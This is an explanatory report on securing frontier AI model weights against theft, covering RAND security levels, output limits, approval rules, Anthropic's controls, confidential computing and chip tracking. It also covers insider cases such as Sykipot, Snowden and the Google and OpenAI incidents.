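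For a single server, RAND suggests an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need more than 28 years to collect 100 gigabytes. RAND describes this rate as "about 100 bits per second", but it is about 110 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second. An engineer who set the limit at 100 bits per second would allow researchers only about 0.4 gigabytes a year.

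Better compression would shorten all these times. If a thief could shrink the example model to 10 gigabytes, 50 full quotas could take it in about six days, though the theft would still last almost three years under the 400-kilobyte limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats the compressibility of weights as a danger in itself and studies ways to reduce it. The paper still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses, and suggests also limiting transfers between machines inside the data center. This would slow a thief who gathered pieces of the model on one server before sending them out.

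A slow theft can still succeed if nobody notices it, so RAND pairs the limits with automatic alarms for unusual traffic and manual checks on a sample of sensitive activity. The alarms add up each user's traffic across sessions, so a thief can't hide a large transfer by splitting it into many small ones.

Another control is to match every message leaving the model's server to an incoming request, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls a "one-in-one-out" policy. Malware on the server then can't send data on its own. An accomplice outside must submit requests, and the company can check its customers' identities and watch their traffic.

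Output limits work because weights are large. They do little to protect a model's architecture, the plan for how its parts fit together, which RAND notes an engineer could memorize. A follow-up by RAND (2026) extends the framework to the protection of algorithms.

### How many people, and how many approvals

RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the output-limited servers, 50 to work in the isolated room and 20 to make copies of the weights. The limits are lower for types of access that could do more damage. Permissions also expire unless renewed, so that people don't keep access they no longer need.

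Changes to security-sensitive code need approval from at least two people, a rule known as multi-party authorization. The code needs as much protection as the weights, because an engineer who could change the interface without a second person's approval could remove the output limit and then copy the weights. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval, whether through a "force" option in the software or by editing the files directly.

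An attacker's chance of success depends on both how many people have access and how many must approve an action. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 1 percent chance of coming under an attacker's control in a given period. The chance that the attacker controls at least one of n people is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If the attacker needs two people, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, because controlling exactly one is no longer enough.

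| People with access | Attacker controls at least one | Attacker controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring a second person's approval cuts the risk by a factor of about 11 in a group of 20, but by only 2.4 in a group of 100. A group of 100 with two approvals is still riskier than a group of 20 with one. A company therefore gains much less than it may think from adding an approval step if hundreds of people can still approve each other's requests.

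Who may approve a request also matters. If the second approval must come from a separate team of five, an attacker needs one of the 100 requesters and one of the five approvers. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is about 3 percent, and the company doesn't have to take access away from anyone.

The weak point in these figures is the assumption that break-ins are independent. Colleagues use the same kind of laptop, login service and device-management software, so one break-in may compromise everyone at once. A 2 percent chance of such a shared failure would raise the figure for 20 people and two approvals from 1.7 to about 3.7 percent. Most of the remaining risk would then come from the shared systems, so cutting the headcount further would hardly help.

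People are not independent either, because they trust each other. An approver who knows the requester may click "approve" without reading the request. If approvers let through half of all malicious requests, the risk for 20 people would be about 10 percent instead of 1.7 percent. It would be higher if the attacker could try again with a different approver. Two dishonest employees might also recruit each other.

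RAND partly addresses both problems. At SL3 it asks for a review by security staff before any sensitive action, and for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if everything else fails. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and putting it into effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change while those employees were asleep.

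### What Anthropic has published since May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), employees who want access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key. They must also give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically.

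Similar but looser controls apply to code changes. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. RAND's stricter rule requires two people for every update to sensitive code.

Anthropic also began limiting the data that could leave the environments holding its weights. Its announcement describes these limits as more specific to protecting weights than two-party authorization, which is one of several practices it took from other security-conscious organizations. Anthropic called the limits preliminary but expected them eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. To set the limits, the company first had to find out what data was leaving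 its systems and why, which was a side benefit.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed output limits and approval by a second person first among ten notable controls. Others allow only approved devices to connect to systems containing weights, and reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations even when the login is valid. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which shortens the useful life of a stolen login. But an hour is more than enough to copy the weights over a fast connection, so preventing copying still depends on the output limit.

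The list doesn't give the output limit or the number of people with access, so an outsider can't repeat the calculations above for Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report lists ten controls of the same kinds, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Keeping weak points secret is reasonable because a thief could use them, but the public then can't tell whether the output limits have exceptions. They may well have had some, because in 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

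The more serious gap is that Anthropic's ASL-3 controls aren't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which includes anyone entitled to use the two-party system. The second approval surely makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it is enough. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

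According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry ensure weight theft would not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access". This standard, which appears in its discussion of AI systems that automate research, goes further than Anthropic's own current protections.

An incident in April 2026 shows the value of separating the right to run a model from the ability to copy it. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, ai.rud.is reports. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody accessed the weights. However, an output limit designed to stop copying doesn't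 prevent unauthorized use of a dangerous model.

### Researchers who need the whole file

The main objection to these restrictions is that they conflict with how researchers work. Engineers want to examine a model's internals when it goes wrong, and interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their answers, do so routinely. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including those built on popular debugging and interpretability software, give users full access to the weights and so don't fit any of its three interfaces.

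Supporters of the limits reply that researchers need to compute with the weights but seldom need to copy them elsewhere. They can run the analysis on the output-limited server and export only a chart or table. How well this works depends on the job. Suppose recording the activity of one layer of a model takes 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A 1-gigabyte quota would then cover 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. To study more text, a researcher would have to move the whole analysis onto the server, along with the software it needs.

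RAND wants code that accesses the weights to include as little outside software as possible, but research tools usually depend on a lot of it, so somebody has to rewrite or review them. The isolated room avoids much of this work, but researchers there lose the internet and easy contact with colleagues.

In May 2026 Anthropic said that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It also planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but it had not concentrated on the physical security that such environments would need. The October update gives no figure for the lost productivity, so the central question in this dispute is still open.

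Independent testers outside the company sometimes have to examine a model more closely than a customer can, but at SL3, RAND would give no third-party service access to the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, proposes a matrix that matches types of access to their risks. Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders usually get. Reviewed functions and output-limited servers would suit these evaluators well, since a company can offer either without handing over the weights.

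### The dispute over output limits

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Part of the disagreement may come from the different systems people have in mind. Researchers can work under an output limit fairly easily, because a day's results may be a few charts, but a public service exists to send out text. At SL3, RAND's output limit applies only to the servers where researchers run their own code, but at SL4 it covers every connection. The total data leaving a protected installation in a year would have to stay below a set percentage of the size of the weights, and RAND suggests 5 percent. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes a token, all of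 that installation's customers would share about 400 tokens a second.

If a company ran many installations, each with its own allowance, a thief who controlled several could combine their allowances. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers sent to customers. Text compresses very well and weights generally don't, so a company can set a lower limit without sending customers less. If compression reduced text to a fifth of its size, the same installation could serve 2,000 tokens a second. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full answer and send questions to the stronger model. The stronger model's replies would have to fit within a few bits. This would protect its weights very tightly, but customers would get only as much of its ability as those bits could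 carry.

Limits are least effective when software enforces them. An administrator with full control of a server can read the weights from its memory without using any approved interface, and can change the program that counts outgoing data. For this reason, RAND moves the output limit into hardware at SL4, for example by using cables that can't carry data faster than the limit, even if a thief controls every program on the server.

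## The case for tying model weights to approved machines

A training run can last for weeks with nobody present to insert a card, so some security designers would put the hardware-bound credential in the computer. A chip in each approved machine would hold a private key and use it to show the machine's identity and what software it is running. A key server would release the decryption key for the weights only to machines that pass this check, so a copy of the encrypted file would be useless on any other machine.

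The design is also meant to protect against administrators who can bypass software limits. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, reports that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere, and the design aims to make that place as small and closed as possible.

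### How programs identify themselves

On an ordinary cluster, scheduling software starts a job and gives it a workload identity, often a certificate that expires within hours. The job presents the certificate to the storage system, which looks up what the job may read. This works much like a card login, except that the job needs an initial secret to obtain its certificate. That secret is often a password or key in a file, and anyone who copies the file can pose as the job.

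Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) keep passwords in an unencrypted settings file to make the demonstration easy to set up in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, their draft NIST guide to protecting AI models in the cloud. They warn readers not to do this in a real system, but the shortcut shows how such files come about.

A key built into a chip doesn't have to be stored in a file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft aimed at RAND's highest security level, applies this to accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Each accelerator that handles protected weights would authenticate with a key anchored in its own hardware. Accelerators would also authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on their host servers. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled one server could add an impostor to the cluster, and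 the other machines would send it the weights.

### How a machine passes the check

The check has two parts. Confidential computing sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read, and turns off the debugging tools that could expose its contents. Remote attestation is a report, signed by the chip, of the machine's hardware and the software it is running.

The report identifies software by its hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it, and the chip adds that hash to a running record:

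new record = hash(old record + hash of the next program)

Software can add to the record but can't set it directly. If malware loads at any stage, the record's final value will be wrong, and nothing that loads later can correct it.

The NIST prototype runs on a rented Microsoft cloud machine with an Intel processor. Key release there works roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the chip's maker gives each chip its own secret and vouches for the signing key that depends on it.
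2. The machine starts and builds up the record of its software.
3. The program that needs the model creates a new key pair and submits the public key for inclusion in the report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the record and the program's public key.
5. A verification service checks the signature and issues a token, which is a signed statement of the results.
6. The program sends the token to the key server, which compares it with a policy listing the approved hardware and software.
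7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key so that only the program's private key can open it.
8. The program opens the reply and decrypts the model inside the protected memory.

An eavesdropper who copies the token in step 6 gains nothing, because the key server's reply works only with a private key that stays in the protected memory. A FIDO key similarly stops relayed logins by tying each signature to one web address.

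The record covers what the machine loaded, so the report may look the same after an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software that is already running. Repeating the check helps only if the new report measures something that the attack has changed. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), which covers how often to repeat attestation and how to reject old reports, was still a public-review draft in July 2026.

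### What a thief gets from a copied file

A thief who copies the encrypted weights can't realistically guess the key. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find a 256-bit key. The thief also can't shrink the weights to fit under an output limit, because rounding off numbers or picking out the useful parts of a model requires decrypting it first.

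The thief's other option is to ask the key server for the key. If the server's policy accepts any genuine chip of a certain type that is running the approved program, the thief could buy such a chip, load the program and pass the check. The weights would still sit in protected memory, but the thief could run the model and would have unlimited time to attack the chip. The policy should therefore list the individual machines that may receive the key.

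Encryption also lets the company revoke a stolen copy. If the company destroys every copy of the decryption key, all the encrypted files become permanently unreadable, including stolen ones. Machines that have already loaded the weights can keep using them until they restart, and a thief who took readable weights is unaffected. If the company destroyed the key by mistake, it would lose its own model. A spare key guards against that but gives thieves another target, and at SL5 RAND bars any other way to retrieve the key.

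### What people still have to approve

Attestation shows that a machine is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit". Someone has to read the code and confirm that it uses the weights only to run the model.

A compromised build computer can turn clean source code into a malicious program, so reading the code is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an extremely fruitful target for this reason. One of their remedies is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and compare the results. An attacker would then have to compromise both build computers in the same way.

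The policy on the key server needs just as much protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the service that holds their key, then edits the policy to let himself decrypt them. He doesn't have to break a chip, because the key server applies the edited policy.

Their study compares three places to put the key server:

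- **The cloud company's key service** is the most convenient, but a stolen administrator account can change its policy.
- **A server that the model's owner runs** avoids that danger, but the owner has to build it securely and write software that checks attestation reports correctly.
- **The protected memory itself** keeps the key from ever leaving the protected area. RAND in effect requires this arrangement from SL4 up, but it is hard to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage.

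The study also suggests keeping the key server disconnected until a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

Employees would still need a card or FIDO key in this design, but they would use it to sign approved code, change the policy or authorize a new group of machines. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Such decisions are rare compared with the constant requests from programs, so people can make them carefully.

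Tying weights to approved machines slows research. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights, so even a researcher studying a model's internals would have to get each program tested and signed before running it. Researchers could run unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network for experiments that don't need direct access to the weights. Those who dislike output limits will probably dislike this rule more, because an output-limited server lets them run any code they want.

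### What current accelerators protect

Confidential computing began on ordinary processors, but most of a model's computation runs on accelerators. The NIST prototype protects a small demonstration model on an Intel processor, so it provides little evidence about protecting a frontier model. According to its *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA supports confidential computing on three generations of accelerators: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

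*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the protection on a server with eight Blackwell accelerators. The system encrypts data passing between the main processor and the accelerators, the commands that start each calculation, and the traffic between accelerators. Encrypting that traffic matters because accelerators sharing a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their 2025 design.

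Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Blackwell relies on the main processor's protected area to isolate the accelerator's memory and check its code, so a flaw in one company's processor can expose weights on another company's accelerator. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, so the scheme depends on whether a thief who has the hardware can extract its keys.

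Current accelerators also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations to leak the weights. An accelerator may check that each small program has a valid signature without checking what a sequence of them does. The accelerator could attest to the order of its tasks, as a 2024 design called Ascend-CC demonstrated. Developers could also merge the operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole. This second approach doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

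### How much speed the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same Blackwell server with the protection on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one accelerator, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests, four accelerators, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight accelerators, tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering requests, one accelerator, standard software | 35–39% |
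| Training, eight accelerators, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training, eight accelerators, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Calculations run at almost full speed, and nearly all the slowdown comes from encrypted communication. On eight accelerators, the model lost about 14 percent of its speed when generating answers of 256 tokens but only about 1 percent with answers of 2,048 tokens, because the accelerators exchange most of their data while the model processes the question. The large loss with standard software comes mainly from the processor waiting for each result before preparing the next step, which a software change can fix.

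Other groups found similar performance losses on the older Hopper generation. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 percent, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports just under 1 percent added delay for a mid-sized model with long inputs. These results are a useful check because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from low figures. None of these figures measures how secure the protection is, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it is secure.

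For a public service, then, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse the protection. Training slows down more. A 60-day run that took 11 to 13 percent longer would finish about a week late. That delay matters in a competitive industry, but it may be acceptable for a dangerous model.

These tests used only one server, but a frontier training run needs many. Network cards normally read an accelerator's memory directly, but the protection on this hardware blocks that route, so data has to pass through the main processor. The encrypted path to each accelerator carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. That is fast enough to load a model, since eight accelerators could take in two terabytes in 25 seconds if each loaded an equal share. Training is different because the servers exchange data throughout the run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, which could be far larger than 13 percent.

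This gap is awkward because long training runs are one of the best arguments for tying weights to machines. A new standard, TDISP, should eventually let accelerators and network cards exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for the tested system. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack of accelerators at close to normal speed, but a training cluster contains many racks.

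### From RAND's verdict in 2024 to late 2026

RAND's experts disagreed about output limits and headcounts but showed "overwhelming agreement" on confidential computing. Many independently raised it as a strategic next step, and RAND concluded that using it correctly would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term. But RAND also judged the technology "not production-ready" in mid-2024, so it recommends it in its SL4 list only "when available".

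That judgment is now out of date for models served from a single machine. NVIDIA has made multi-accelerator protection generally available, with attestation reports that cover the accelerators and the switches between them. It has also published a design for delivering an encrypted model to a customer's own building, where a key-release service unlocks it only after attestation. This would help with one of the hardest settings on RAND's list, in which another organization runs the machines. The model developer Cohere also offers an encrypted service, although its *Security Model* presents the service mainly as protection for customers' prompts and responses.

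Adoption is at an early stage. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 18 percent of respondents used confidential computing in production, 57 percent were piloting it, and 84 percent had problems validating attestation. The survey covers more than AI developers, so it can't show how many frontier models have this protection. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027 at about 70 percent.

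RAND's caution still applies to large training runs. The SL5 draft aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029 and warns that designing new security features into accelerators takes years. A company that wants these features in its next generation of machines has to press the manufacturers now.

### Licenses that make a chip stop working

A key server controls access to one company's weights but can't stop a thief from running unencrypted weights on other machines. Some policy researchers would also control the chips, because a thief needs enough computing power to use a stolen model. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed versions of this idea in 2024, mainly as a way to enforce export controls.

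Under one proposal, a chip would need an offline license that its owner has to renew. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can fetch the license on another computer. The card login works in reverse here, with the authority signing and the chip checking the signature:

1. The chip produces its serial number and a new random number.
2. The owner sends both to the licensing authority, which checks whether this owner may have the chip.
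3. The authority signs a license containing both numbers and an allowance, such as 90 days of running time.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built in at the factory, and starts counting.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new license.

A smuggled chip could run for at most 90 days after its last license renewal. But the license doesn't identify the model on the chip, so a thief with access to licensed chips could still run stolen weights on them.

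The main objection is the risk of sabotage. Whoever controls the signing key could refuse renewals and shut down a rival's or an ally's data center. An attacker who stole the key could license smuggled chips, and a long outage at the authority could stop lawful work. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile states. Longer allowances make accidental shutdowns less likely but give smugglers more time. Offline licenses for AI chips were still a proposal in late 2026.

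### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are less drastic because they don't have to disable anything. In the version based on network signals, a server at a known place sends a random challenge, and the chip signs it and replies. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least about 17 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. A slow network can also make a chip look too far away, so a late reply justifies an inspection but doesn't establish that the chip was smuggled.

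The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced AI chips to have a way to track them. Under the draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could mean inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips. Inspections and company statements need no change to the hardware.

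Chip makers object to the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so we have only his word for it. The claim is plausible, though, because a chip that can sign an attestation report already has the key it needs to sign a location challenge.

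The objections also concern trade and privacy. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report from June 2026, the industry association fears lost exports. Three companies that develop location technology replied that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, and acknowledged they would profit from the bill. Tracking also reveals where a customer keeps its computers, which foreign governments may not accept. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking.

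By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a tracking requirement, but one may be close. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the same package in November, so it may well be among the three Scott approved.

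## Whether the thief already holds a working card and PIN

A company that ties its weights to approved machines still needs a login for the people who choose those machines. That login stops some attackers better than others. A stranger who finds a card with a random six-digit PIN has about a 1 in 333,000 chance of unlocking it. A dishonest employee already has a card and knows its PIN, and malicious software on an honest employee's computer may be able to use both. People who favor output limits worry mainly about dishonest employees and infected computers, while people who favor hardware keys worry more about strangers.

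### Why two factors can fail together

Security specialists call the card and the PIN two factors. Requiring both makes sense because a thief then has to get two things, and the chance of that is

P(both) = P(card) × P(PIN given card)

P(card) is the chance that the thief gains use of the card, and P(PIN given card) is the chance that a thief who has the card can also supply the PIN. If the factors are independent, having the card doesn't help with the PIN, so the second probability stays as low as the chance of guessing it. Anything that gives away the PIN along with the card pushes that probability toward 1, and at 1 the PIN adds no protection.

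Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 1 percent chance of taking a given employee's card in a year.

| Situation | P(PIN given card) | P(both) in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder has a random six-digit PIN | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| One holder in 100 uses one of the three most common PINs | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One holder in 20 keeps the PIN with the card | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 2,000 |
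| This holder has written the PIN on the card | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The average risk depends mostly on the few employees who are careless with their PINs. If 19 employees out of 20 memorize random PINs and the twentieth writes the number on the card, the average risk is nearly 17,000 times what it would be if all 20 were careful. Longer PINs could increase the average risk if they lead more people to write them down. Going from six digits to eight makes the careful employees 100 times safer but hardly changes the average, which rises by a fifth if one more person in 100 starts writing the PIN down.

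Malware also makes the two risks dependent, because one infection can expose both the card and the PIN. Suppose a computer has a 2 percent chance of infection in a year, and its user types the PIN on it with the card inserted. The chance of losing both is then about 2 percent. If the card and the PIN each had an independent 2 percent chance of exposure, the chance of losing both would be 0.04 percent, one-fiftieth as high.

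### Lost cards and cards that nobody returns

The PIN works best against a stranger who finds a lost card, because the chip locks after three wrong guesses. According to Hill Air Force Base's *Keep your common access card safe, secure*, military staff also use the CAC to enter installations and to verify health benefits at medical centers. These uses give them many chances to lose the card, but also a reason to take it with them when they leave their desks.

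A card left in the reader is riskier. If the holder has typed the PIN and walked away, the chip may still be unlocked, so anyone who sits down at the desk can use both factors. Requiring the PIN or a fingerprint for every use would help, but requiring only a touch wouldn't, because the intruder can touch the key too.

A contractor who keeps a card after the contract ends still knows the PIN, so P(PIN given card) is 1. The contractor would also pass a fingerprint check. The main remaining barrier is revocation, which depends on a manager telling the issuing office that the contractor has left. If a company lost 600 contractors a year and failed to report 2 percent of the departures, 12 former contractors would keep a working login each year. A thief would have to steal about 4 million cards with random PINs to expect to unlock 12 of them. Most former contractors mean no harm, but such a company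 would probably gain more from connecting its card office to its payroll records than from adding a digit to the PIN. A second approver would also help if they knew who had left.

### Malware that used cards in the reader

In January 2012, the security firm AlienVault described a version of the Sykipot malware that could use the Defense Department's smart cards. SecureIDNews (2012) reported that the attackers infected their targets' computers through an email attachment. The malware recorded the PIN as the holder typed it and could then act as the holder while the card stayed in the reader. According to AlienVault's original analysis, *Sykipot variant hijacks DOD and Windows smart cards* (AT&T Cybersecurity), the attackers used this access to log on to remote systems that required a card.

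The private key stayed secret inside the chip, but the attackers didn't need a copy because they could have the chip sign for them. The weak point was the computer, which handled both the PIN and the requests to the card.

AlienVault found this version in dozens of attack samples from the previous year and thought it dated from about March 2011. But it was studying the program itself, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Using Sykipot Variant to Attack Defense Department Smart Cards* noted that nobody knew what data the attackers had taken, if any. The samples are good evidence that attackers had built a way around the card's two factors, but not of how often it worked.

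The early reports focused on ActivClient, the software that connected the cards to Windows computers. Paul Nelson, writing on an Apple mailing list, thought this focus was a mistake, since any computer on which malware can record typing has the same weakness. Colvin (2012) replied in *Malware targeting ActivIdentity smart cards* that the attack needed the card to stay in the reader. Removing the card therefore helps, but malware can wait until the holder next inserts it.

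If the card had used a fingerprint instead of a PIN, the malware would have had no number to record, but it could still have used the card once the holder unlocked it. Requiring a touch would have given more protection, because each touch would have allowed only one signature. Requiring a second approver would have been the best protection for actions such as copying model weights, since infecting one computer doesn't provide a colleague's approval. It would not have protected files the holder could open alone.

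### The colleague who lent Snowden his certificate

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed classified documents in 2013. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo to the House Judiciary Committee, describes how a colleague helped Snowden. The colleague, a civilian NSA employee, admitted to the FBI that he had let Snowden use his certificate to reach classified information, although he knew the agency had denied Snowden that access. At Snowden's request, the colleague also typed his password at Snowden's computer. Snowden captured the password without the colleague's knowledge and used it to get even more access.

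Snowden has publicly denied stealing a colleague's password, according to Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password*. The colleague had a reason to say he was tricked, so his account of the password deserves some caution. His admission that he knowingly lent the certificate is easier to believe because it hurt him. The NSA revoked his security clearance and proposed to dismiss him, and he resigned in January 2014.

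Both factors failed because their owner shared them. The NSA had already correctly refused Snowden access, but the borrowed certificate let him use its owner's permissions.

Bauman did not say whether the colleague's private key was on a card or in a file on a computer. If it was on a card, the captured password would have been useless once the colleague took the card away. If it was in a file, Snowden might have been able to copy it and log in whenever he liked. Requiring the colleague's fingerprint or touch would have made Snowden ask for help with each login, and repeated requests might have made the colleague suspicious. Neither requirement would have stopped the first login, because the colleague was willing to help.

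A second approver might not have stopped it either, because the request would have come in the name of someone entitled to the information. The approver would have had to ask why the requester wanted it, and an approval rule that checks only the requester's name doesn't require that.

### The Google engineer and the borrowed badge

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. During the same period he was in talks to join one technology company in China and was founding another.

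Ding's badge helped him hide his absence while he was in China. The indictment alleged that another employee scanned it at his Google building, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors said at the trial that Ding had asked a former intern of his to do it.

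Anyone holding Ding's badge could evidently scan in as him. A PIN would have made little difference because Ding could have shared it, but a fingerprint reader at the door would probably have exposed the trick. Neither measure would have stopped the theft, because Ding used his own access to the documents.

A second approver would have been impractical for files shared so widely. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and argued that Google had therefore not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The jury rejected that argument, but given that figure, Google could probably have reduced the risk most by giving fewer people access.

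An output limit designed for weights would not have caught Ding either. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, less than 1 percent of the 1-gigabyte monthly quota that RAND suggests for a researcher. According to Bloomberg Government, the scheme was uncovered in late 2023, when Google learned that Ding had given a public presentation to investors in China. The copying had begun more than a year and a half earlier.

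A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not provided enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade secret counts stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

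Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years. A sentence of under a year may not deter someone who expects to build a company on what he steals, so AI developers can't rely much on the courts to make up for loose access controls.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer was not authorized to use the room, where meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

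Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors later said he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. By late November he was free on bond and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case, Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

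*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that the engineer asked a productivity tool about the company's meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. If the allegations are true, no login factor failed. A fingerprint or touch at login would only have confirmed that he was the employee he claimed to be. A card reader on the conference room door might have kept him out, and a second approver for large uploads might have noticed the files going to Dropbox.

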